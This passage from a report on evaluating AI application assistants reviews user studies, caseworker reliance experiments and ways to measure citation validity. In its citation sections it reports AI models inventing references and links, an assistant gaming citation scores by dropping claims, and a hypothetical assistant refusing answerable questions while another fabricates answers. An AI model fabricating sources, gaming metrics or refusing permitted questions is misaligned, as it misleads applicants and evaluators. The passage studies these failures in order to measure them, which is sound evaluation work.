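Applicants could easily have the same difficulty. Someone with a disability may ask whether their savings are too high for food benefits without mentioning the disability, because they don't know that it can change the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between how people describe their own problems and the tidy cases in most tests. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors could reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and their own questions alone. A benchmark question that already contains all the relevant facts doesn't test whether an assistant can get them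 by asking.

### What newer studies add

The Oxford data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that asked better questions could recover some of the information that users leave out, but users would still need it to make clear which of its suggestions to act on.

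Several later studies test newer models without real users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on written questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, and argues that a test's format affects how often models seem to make this mistake. Neither study can show whether the gap between models and users has narrowed.

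People with medical training may get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, while those without one got 32.4%. Medical students probably know better than most patients which symptoms to mention and which answers are plausible.

Helping professionals does not always change outcomes for the people they serve. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had a language model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favoured the model, but the difference could be due to chance.

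Repeating the Oxford experiment with a current assistant and questions about applications would not cost much. The original 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

### Why simulated users did not predict the result

Developers often have a second language model play the user instead of recruiting people, as Vals AI did for its food benefits test. Bean and colleagues also tried this. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models in a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the results for real people.

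The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. When choosing a level of care, simulated patients nearly always got a scenario right in all ten attempts or in none, while real people's results varied much more. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results had no relationship.

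A likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole written scenario in front of it and describes it clearly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found similar behaviour in customer service. They had 451 people carry out 165 tasks with an AI agent's help, such as booking a flight or returning an order, and had 31 models play the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the details at the start, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

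Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely each simulator resembled real customers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so developers cannot assume that the next generation of models will imitate them better.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same customer service agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited real people for 18 of the tasks and found that simulated users had made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy. Real users in the United States succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks that simulated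 users had always failed, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks where simulated users had succeeded three times out of five.

Chance probably explains part of that pattern, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated attempts, and five failures in a row may be partly bad luck. Simulated users are still useful for finding faults cheaply, such as an assistant losing track of a client's income partway through a conversation, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many real applicants will get the right answer.

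### Right and wrong suggestions for 125 caseworkers

Participants in the Oxford study had to get good advice out of the model and then decide whether to follow it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested only the second step, in an experiment with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles-area nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the food benefit, without looking anything up. The researchers based the questions on common agency errors, and specialists who audit SNAP cases checked the answers.

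The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and showed the other 94 a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. They had collected right and wrong suggestions from language models in advance, and they chose which to show in order to control the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot. They used ten levels of accuracy, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

| Accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain (points) |
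|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 |

Even poor suggestions raised the average score, because they were right more often than the caseworkers were on their own. The gains levelled off as the suggestions became more accurate. Caseworkers with nearly perfect suggestions scored only 3 points higher than the group with the next most accurate suggestions, and more than 20 points lower than they would have by following every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers scored 65% with perfect suggestions and 22% with none. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau", and think it comes from a lack of trust.

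Caseworkers also followed bad advice. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Score with no suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | With a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 13% | 68% |

Gosciak and colleagues report that a wrong chatbot suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions by about two-thirds (60% based on the figures in the table). Many caseworkers would therefore have answered correctly without a suggestion.

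The size of that fall is uncertain because it is based on only four questions. The researchers also classified questions as easy or hard by how well the control group had answered them. Some questions will have counted as easy because the control group was lucky, which exaggerates the fall, and chance probably exaggerates the gains on hard questions too. Three questions that the researchers chose beforehand and showed to everyone provide a better check. Caseworkers got 58% of these right with no suggestion, 25% with a wrong one and 82% with a right one, so wrong suggestions clearly do reduce accuracy.

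Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (correlation 0.04). About three-quarters of them called its suggestions very or extremely helpful, but the typical question took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

### Why the researchers fixed the accuracy

A trial of a particular chatbot starts to go out of date when the next model appears. Gosciak and colleagues instead fixed the chatbot's accuracy at 60%, 80% or 100% and measured how caseworkers responded. An agency whose chatbot improves from 80% to 95% can use the same results to estimate how much the improvement would help. In this case it would help disappointingly little, and training staff to recognise good suggestions might help more.

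This works only if people respond to future chatbots in the same way. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but more convincing ones. As chatbots improve, caseworkers may also trust them more, and so accept more of their correct suggestions but also more of their wrong ones.

The drawback of this design is that caseworkers did not converse with a chatbot, so they did not have to phrase a question, decide which facts about the client to mention or ask a follow-up. Many of Oxford's participants went wrong at these steps. SNAP specialists also helped to pick the most helpful correct suggestion for each question. The researchers separately tested the chatbot that had inspired the experiment, built by the company Nava, on 89 of the questions. It got 85% right in the multiple-choice version but 76% when answering in its own words, often because it focused on minor details.

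The experiment left out citations too, although Nava's chatbot quotes the policies it relies on. Citations might help caseworkers notice a wrong suggestion or persuade them to accept a right one. On the job, caseworkers can search the web or ask a colleague, so they might do better than 49% without a chatbot.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the assistant when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. There are two ways to fail. Overreliance is following a wrong suggestion, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose a caseworker sees 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right:

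| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Right suggestions (80)** | 60: appropriate | 20: underreliance |
| **Wrong suggestions (20)** | 12: overreliance | 8: appropriate |

Over the 100 cases, the caseworker relied on the assistant appropriately 68 times, following 60 correct suggestions and overruling eight wrong ones. Someone who overrules a wrong suggestion may still choose a wrong answer, so suppose the caseworker found the right one in five of those eight cases. They would then score 65%, compared with 80% if they had followed every suggestion, because they corrected five of the assistant's mistakes but introduced 20 of their own.

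Having them check might still be worthwhile if the five corrected mistakes would have led eligible families not to apply, while most of the 20 new ones only made clients bring an unnecessary document. A study should therefore report the two kinds of failure separately and record how serious each mistake was.

The overall share of suggestions that people follow is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. This caseworker followed 72 out of 100. Another could also follow 72, of which 70 were right and two wrong, but would have relied on the assistant appropriately 88 times. In the Los Angeles experiment, the chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on how often caseworkers agreed with it. Their general tendency to agree mattered more.

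A count like this also credits the assistant with answers that people already knew. A control group shows how often this happens on average. An evaluator can instead ask each person for an answer before showing the assistant's suggestion, then see whether they change it. This measures each person's reliance directly, but in ordinary work people may not commit to an answer first.

### Nava's pilot and the 40% figure

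*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot in real casework, with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites that deal with many new clients quickly than at those that work with the same people for a long time.

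By comparison, GSA, the agency that manages the US government's buildings and much of its purchasing, found that 35% of its employees used its internal chatbot at least once in the first five weeks. Both figures suggest that many people given a chatbot at work will not use it at first. They do not show that Nava's tool was more popular, because they cover different periods and different kinds of staff.

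Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some of the reasons caseworkers did not use the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that it existed. Others already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried that the rules were out of date. The chatbot also had no information about local shelters and hotlines. A controlled task could not have revealed most of this, because it puts the suggestions in front of participants.

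The pilot had a comparison group, but its results on whether the chatbot reduced the burden on caseworkers were inconclusive. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and a low response rate to the final survey. Opinions of the chatbot were mixed, with 40% saying they would recommend it. Its Net Promoter Score, the percentage of people who would recommend a product minus the percentage of detractors, was 11, so about 29% were detractors.

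Nava's headline result is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This figure comes from the experiment, in which caseworkers averaged 49.0% without suggestions and 70.4% with them. The rise is 21.4 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms (21.4 ÷ 49.0), which Nava appears to have rounded down. A reader who mistook the 40% for percentage points would expect caseworkers to score 89% with suggestions.

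The 40% gain in accuracy comes from an experiment that used invented clients and suggestions the researchers had selected. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* says that the evaluation used the trial and the pilot to demonstrate the gain, which could give the impression that caseworkers became more accurate with real clients. The gain is also an average that depends on how many caseworkers the researchers assigned to each level of chatbot accuracy. More than half of those with suggestions had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, and the average would have been smaller if more of them had been assigned to the lower levels.

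### Recruiting applicants and setting realistic tasks

A study of an application assistant should recruit people who are about to apply, for example through high schools, job centres and benefits offices. Recruiting through websites that pay research participants is faster, and both the Oxford team and Zhou's team did so, but members of these sites are used to following instructions on a screen and are less likely to struggle with online forms. Recruiting only the assistant's existing users would leave out everyone who tried it and gave up.

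Applicants can work on their own applications or on an invented case. Their own applications are more realistic, because they know their lives and care about the result, but someone has to check their documents to establish the right answers. With an invented case, the evaluator already knows the answers. The facts of the case should be presented as applicants would normally see them, in documents such as payslips and letters, with some irrelevant details. Oxford's scenarios included extra information for this reason. After three small pilots, the researchers rewrote the scenarios to address the participant as "you".

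How participants are paid affects how hard they try. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, so a small bonus for each right answer can make them more careful. Even with a bonus, they lose almost nothing if an invented applicant misses a deadline. Their payment should not depend on whether they follow the assistant or how highly they rate it.

In the caseworker experiment, 37% of participants failed an attention check, a question with instructions to select an obviously wrong answer, which tested whether they were reading the instructions. Gosciak and colleagues kept these participants in the main analysis because real caseworkers are often distracted too. Among those who passed, the average gain from suggestions was almost the same, at 21 points.

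Removing everyone who fails the check can bring back selection bias if the assistant itself affects how closely people read. About 74% of caseworkers who saw no suggestions passed, compared with 60% of those who saw them. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to place the check before people see the assistant, or to report the results with and without those who failed.

The sample also has to include enough people from each group the assistant will serve. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the customer service agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes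 from only 22 people.

A developer who tested the agent only with the first group would have considerably overestimated how well it worked for the second. Simulated users would not have revealed the problem, because they also predicted the second group's results less well. If two groups are the same size and the difference in benefit between them is as large as the average benefit, a study needs about four times as many people to detect that difference as to detect the average benefit.

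## Citation validity: what it means and how to measure it

The caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. Developers usually try to solve this problem with citations, which let people check an answer before they rely on it. That only works if the citations are sound. Citation validity is the degree to which cited sources exist, are current and support the claims attached to them. Because a citation can meet one of these criteria and fail another, a single percentage can't fully describe citation validity.

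### Six tests, for two kinds of source

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. A displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and not always reliably. For application assistants, it helps to split the questions further and to treat the applicant's own documents separately from an institution's rules.

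| Test | Applicant's own document | Institution's rules |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | The applicant uploaded this file | Somebody really published this page |
| It opens | The link leads to the right line of a long PDF | The link leads to the rule, not the home page |
| It supports the claim | The transcript shows the same grade as the answer | The page gives the same deadline, for this type of applicant |
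| No claim lacks support | Every fact on the form has a source | Every rule in the answer has a source |
| It is authoritative | An official transcript, not a CV | The admissions office or agency, not a forum |
| It is current | The latest transcript | The page for this application cycle |

Invented sources are mainly a problem for models that write references from memory. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six short literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 references were invented. The rate ranged from one in 35 for a general review of depression to 11 in 24 for a specialised review of binge eating. An assistant that can cite only numbered passages from its own store has much less opportunity to invent a source, so the sources it cites should nearly always exist.

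A working link can still be of little use. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* found that some of the chatbot's links led only to an organisation's main website, where the reader would have had to search for the fact.

A source's authority depends on the claim it is cited for. A federal website is an excellent source on federal food benefit rules, but it may be the wrong source for rules that vary by state, such as how much a household may have in savings. A citation to the applicant's own documents shows only where a statement came from. If a student's CV wrongly lists them as captain of the debating team and an answer repeats this, the citation is valid even though the statement is false.

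Some claims need both kinds of source. "Your average of 3.4 is above the college's minimum of 3.0" needs the transcript for the first number and the college's page for the second. Neither source alone supports the whole claim, so an evaluator who checks citations one at a time could mark both as inadequate.

### Precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Here is an invented answer about applying to a college:

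| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline is 5 January | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The fee is $80 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Test scores are optional | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Two teachers must send letters | 2 | 0 | No |
| The college interviews every applicant | 0 | 0 | No |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **3 of 5** |

Recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. EZCollegeApp instead reported the share of answers with at least one valid citation, a test that longer answers pass more easily. This answer would score 100% on that measure, although two of its five claims have no support.

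An assistant can also improve its scores by leaving out claims. If it dropped the last two claims and their citations, precision and recall would both rise to 100%, but the applicant would not learn that the college might want letters. Evaluators should therefore also report whether the answer covers what the applicant needs.

The basic test of whether a source supports a claim comes from Attributable to Identified Sources, a framework proposed in 2021. A claim passes if a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, ..." with the claim filled in. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge the citations of four AI search engines. They measured precision, the share of citations that support their statements, and recall, the share of statements worth verifying that are fully supported by their citations. Average precision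 was 74.5%. Bing Chat had higher precision than NeevaAI (89.5% against 72.0%) but lower recall (58.7% against 67.6%). In the same year, a benchmark called ALCE automated the judging with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, added partial credit when comparing 45 entries to a research competition. Full support counted as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Sentences without a citation lowered recall but not precision, so one entry with many uncited sentences scored 0.70 on precision and only 0.45 on recall. To save money, the judges checked only the first citation for each sentence, so adding poor citations after a good one did not lower a system's score.

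### Why a similarity score is a poor test of support

Liu and colleagues describe their result for EZCollegeApp as "strong citation validity", based on the finding that 92% of citations scored above 0.7 for cosine similarity. To calculate this score, an embedding model first converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

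cos(*A*, *B*) = (*A* · *B*) ÷ (|*A*| × |*B*|)

*A* · *B* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. |*A*| is the length of vector *A*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Scores can be as low as −1, but for pairs of texts they usually fall between 0 and 1, as *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) explains.

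A simple embedding might have three numbers. The first measures how much a text is about deadlines, the second measures how much it is about a particular college, and the third is 1 for November and −1 for January. A passage giving a deadline of 1 November might be (3, 2, 1), and an answer giving 1 January would be (3, 2, −1). Their similarity is (9 + 4 − 1) ÷ 14, or 0.86. The answer passes the 0.7 test because its first two numbers match the passage's, even though its date is as wrong as this embedding allows.

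Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a tidy meaning, but they have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence in which additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Adding "not" reverses its meaning, yet the two versions have a similarity of 0.98.

Numbers cause similar trouble. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models with questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two possible answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which EZCollegeApp's developers name as a model they might use, scored 50.6% on the main version of the test. Deng and colleagues left out dates because comparing them is more complex, so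 there is little reason to expect better results on deadlines.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested whether similarity scores can separate faithful answers from unfaithful ones. When the errors were artificial, created by swapping in the answer to a different question, a similarity-based detector caught about 96% of them with no false alarms. When the errors were real ones from ChatGPT, a detector set to catch about 95% of them also flagged every faithful answer. Developers who test their checker on artificial errors could therefore overestimate how well it works on real ones.

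EZCollegeApp's rule has three further problems. First, the system can use cosine similarity to find passages that resemble the question, and an answer usually resembles its question too, so a high score partly reflects how the passage was found. Second, the threshold has no fixed meaning. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the way a model learns its embeddings can make the scores arbitrary, so 0.7 may be strict for one model and lenient for another. Third, the rule can reject good citations, since a correct answer as short as "3.8" may not closely resemble a 300-word passage from a transcript. Some of the 8% of citations that failed may therefore have been good.

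Many facts on an application allow a simpler check. A program can extract the date, amount or grade from both the answer and the passage and test whether they match. This would catch an answer that gives 1 January where the passage has 1 November. A person or a language model would still need to read both texts to catch an answer that gives the right date for the wrong type of applicant.

The 92% also tells us little about citations to college rules, because the answers in that test drew on an invented student's own documents.

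### Audits in 2025 and 2026

The largest audit of whether sources support claims comes from medicine. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 questions. Its system, SourceCheckup, split the answers into statements and used a language model to compare each statement with its cited source, for about 58,000 pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

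The same assistant can look much better when it is scored by the share of statements that are supported than by the share of answers that are fully supported. If each statement has a 10% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, 41% of five-statement answers will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.9⁵).

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. A language model made the last two checks.

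| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking only links or relevance would have rated all four models highly and ranked them wrongly. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links, but its sources supported its factual claims much less often than Claude Opus 4.5's did.

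A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence, did not mention the fact, or left the judge uncertain, so the last column doesn't mean that half of the facts were false. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to the earlier sentences that had none, though the model may have cited the page only for the last sentence. The study had 130 questions, but the published success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30 of them. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

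Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They report this as an average drop of 42%, but it is 42 percentage points. The scores for links and relevance hardly changed. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer searches may also produce longer reports with more sentences per citation, which the software would have counted against them. Either way, an assistant probably shouldn't run a long search to answer a simple question, such as when one college's deadline is.

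Links fail more often in some products than this table suggests. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. They looked up the failed links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links neither opened nor had an archived copy, which suggests that the model had invented them. The other failed links did have archived copies, so they had once worked.

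A system that invents links should be limited to citing pages it has retrieved, while one that cites dead links needs a more up-to-date index. OpenAI's research agent had a fairly high failure rate of 10.1%, but about two-thirds of its failed links led to pages that had once existed. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the failed links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links lower bounds, which seems too confident because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

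They also gave three models a tool for checking links before finishing an answer. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visitors. Any application assistant could easily run a check like this, but it tests only whether pages open.

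Invented sources have already harmed people who submitted them. Rao and colleagues cite *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a court punished a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. An applicant who relies on an invented rule may never learn why the application failed.

### Human judges and model judges

An audit of this size can't rely on people alone, so its results depend on how well a language model judges whether a source supports a claim. In an early version of the SourceCheckup paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

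Agreement was much lower in the study by Thakur and colleagues, where human judges and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 56% of 6,742 sentences. Most disagreements involved the middle option, partial support. The human judges found no support for 35% of sentences, while GPT-4o found none for only 18%. With partial support counted as half, the average score was 53% from the human judges and 64% from GPT-4o, so changing the judge could raise an assistant's score by 11 points. The two largely agreed on which entries were better, so a model judge seems more reliable for ranking assistants than for deciding whether an assistant is good enough.

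On a separate set of topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The model may have helped them notice things, or they may just have deferred to it. Evaluators who want independent human judgments should hide the model's verdict from the judges.

Another person re-examined 537 cases where GPT-4o and a human judge disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge only about a third of the time. Human judges sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, gave partial credit for a shared theme, or treated similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as the same. A judge that makes this last mistake might confuse "early action" with "early decision" in college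 admissions, although only early decision commits the student to attend.

Even a fairly good judge can distort an audit. In Sinha's tests, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 7% of faithful ones. Suppose it judges 1,000 claims, of which 50 lack support. It will flag about 34 of those 50 and about 66 of the other 950, so the assistant appears to have an error rate of 10% instead of 5%. If 400 claims lack support, it will flag 268 of them and 42 of the rest, which gives 31% instead of 40%. The good assistant looks worse than it is and the bad one looks better. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

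true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the first assistant, this gives (0.10 − 0.07) ÷ (0.67 − 0.07), or 5%. The judge's error rates have to be measured on the same kind of material, since a model that judges encyclopedia answers well may do badly on benefit rules. People should check a random sample of the claims the judge accepted, as well as some it flagged. Newer models are probably better judges than GPT-4o-mini, but the evaluator still has to measure how much better.

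### Outdated sources

A citation can pass every other test and still mislead because it is out of date. If an assistant gives last year's deadline and cites the college's own page from last year, a student could apply late even though the source is real and official, it fully supports the answer, and citation precision and recall are both 100%.

Retrieval systems are prone to returning passages about the wrong period because they match topics much better than dates. *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017. A passage about a director-general from another period is just as close in topic, so an ordinary system may return it. On a benchmark of passages with similar content but different dates, the best earlier system designed for the problem ranked the right passage first 19.9% of the time.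 Hassani and colleagues raised this to 25.4% by adding a separate component that compares time periods.

Application assistants can avoid the problem more easily, because most rules apply to a known admissions cycle. A developer can label each stored page with its year of entry and let the assistant search only the pages for the applicant's year. EZCollegeApp records when it saved each page, but its developers collect new copies by hand from time to time and acknowledge that policies may change in between. They suggest warning users when information is more than about six months old.

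Age alone is a poor guide to whether a saved page is current. A page saved on 20 July may still show last year's deadline, but on 1 November it will be less than four months old, so no warning will appear. The assistant needs both the date it saved the page and the cycle the page describes. An evaluator can test this by storing last year's and this year's versions of the same page, with different deadlines, and recording which one the assistant cites. For benefits, the test should cover the dates when income limits or payment amounts change.

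### What a standard has to specify

Two careful evaluators could give the same assistant very different scores if they treat blocked links differently. Onweller and colleagues counted a link as broken if the website blocked their software. Rao and colleagues did not count a link as broken if it returned the usual code for a blocked visitor, and when they checked such links with a real browser, 99.7% worked. These links made up between 7% and 17% of each model's links in their larger test, so counting them as broken could alone double or triple the failure rate.

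| What to specify | One reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Unit of claim | Each date, amount, requirement or personal fact counts separately |
| Source text | A dated copy of the page as the assistant saw it, plus a check against the institution's current rules |
| Judge | A named model for every claim, with people checking a random sample |
| Denominator | All claims that need support for recall; all citations for precision |
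| Blocked pages | Open them in a normal browser before counting them as failures |
| Repetition | Ask each question several times and report how much the results vary |

When an assistant works in several steps, evaluators need to choose carefully which text to check its citations against. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare sentences in a report with the system's own plan, research notes and list of links, and are told they need not open the web pages. This is a sensible way to find which step introduced an error, but it would be too lenient as a test of citation validity, because a sentence can match the notes even when the notes misreport the page.

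A source's authority should be scored separately from whether it supports the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits answers into small units, checks each against the cited evidence, and records whether the supporting source is credible. An answer that faithfully reflects an unreliable website therefore does not count as a success.

Citation tests need to be repeated because the same question can produce different results. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that sometimes appear above search results. For 33% of queries, the summary appeared on some attempts but not others. If an assistant cites the wrong page one time in five, a single test run could miss the error.

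Refusals are harder to score. Suppose two assistants face the same 50 questions, of which 40 have an answer in the available sources.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers | 40 | 30 |
| Unsupported answers | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals | 0 | 20 |
| Supported share of answers given | 80% | 100% |
| Supported share of answerable questions | 100% | 75% |

Assistant A made up an answer to all ten questions that had no answer, while assistant B refused ten questions it could have answered. Either could be reported as scoring 100%, so a standard should require both percentages and the number of made-up answers. In a real case from the audit by Onweller and colleagues, all the links from the model Pixtral Large worked, but it produced a report with citations for only 17% of questions.

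Serious errors also need their own measure, because precision and recall count a wrong deadline the same as a wrong remark about the campus. A standard could weight deadlines, eligibility rules and required documents more heavily, but any set of weights would be partly arbitrary, and a good average could still hide a few disastrous answers. It seems better to list the high-stakes types of claim before testing and report their error rate separately. An assistant with 90% recall and no wrong deadlines is probably better than one with 96% recall and two wrong deadlines in every 100 answers.

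### Do citations improve decisions?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when citations were present, even when the citations were random and unrelated to the answer. EZCollegeApp raters also said that citations increased their trust, but this is weak evidence that the citations were valid, because irrelevant ones might have had the same effect.

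People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed problems, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already had doubts were probably more likely to.

People may not notice a bad citation even when they look more closely. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that participants spent longer on their first answer and clicked more when it came with references, but found no evidence that invalid links in that answer lowered their trust. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but its result gives no reason to expect users to catch bad citations themselves.

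Experts have the knowledge to check a model's citations, and some do. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described checking which sources a model had used, and said that this gave them a sense of security. But an expert's involvement does not guarantee valid references. In *Evolving Consultation*, eye doctors answered questions with help from GPT-4o. Their answers became more coherent, comprehensive and safe, but the improvement in factual accuracy was not statistically significant. Of the references in the assisted answers, 44% were invented, compared with 5% when the model answered alone. The researchers did not test that difference statistically, and they suggest that the doctors may have replaced some of the model's sound references.

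Bad references can also get past several readers. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 published biomedical papers, or only about one in 900 of the papers screened. All 2,810 papers had passed peer review.

Checking citations takes effort, which is part of the problem. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each key claim should link to specific evidence and be easy to check. EZCollegeApp shows the full text of each cited passage in a panel the student can open. That is much better than a link to a website, but a student with 50 answers to review is unlikely to read 50 passages of several hundred words. Showing the one relevant sentence next to the answer, with the date of the page, would let the student spot a wrong deadline quickly.

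None of these experiments tested whether citations help applicants make better decisions. An extension of the Los Angeles experiment could test this by randomly showing each suggestion with no citation, a link to the source, or the relevant sentence from it. When a suggestion was wrong, the source would state the correct rule, so anyone who read it could spot the mistake. The researchers would record how often people opened the source and how often they answered correctly. If citations work as intended, people should reject more of the wrong suggestions and accept at least as many of the right ones. If citations only raise trust, people should accept more right and wrong suggestions alike.

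## A worked evaluation plan: sample size, ethics, cost and reporting

An experiment on citations takes a few weeks, but finding out whether an assistant helps more students earn degrees takes most of a decade. It makes sense to run the quick, cheap tests first and start the slow, expensive ones only if the assistant passes. The plan below does this for an imaginary assistant that suggests colleges to American students in their final year of high school, answers their questions with citations, helps with forms and sends reminders before deadlines.

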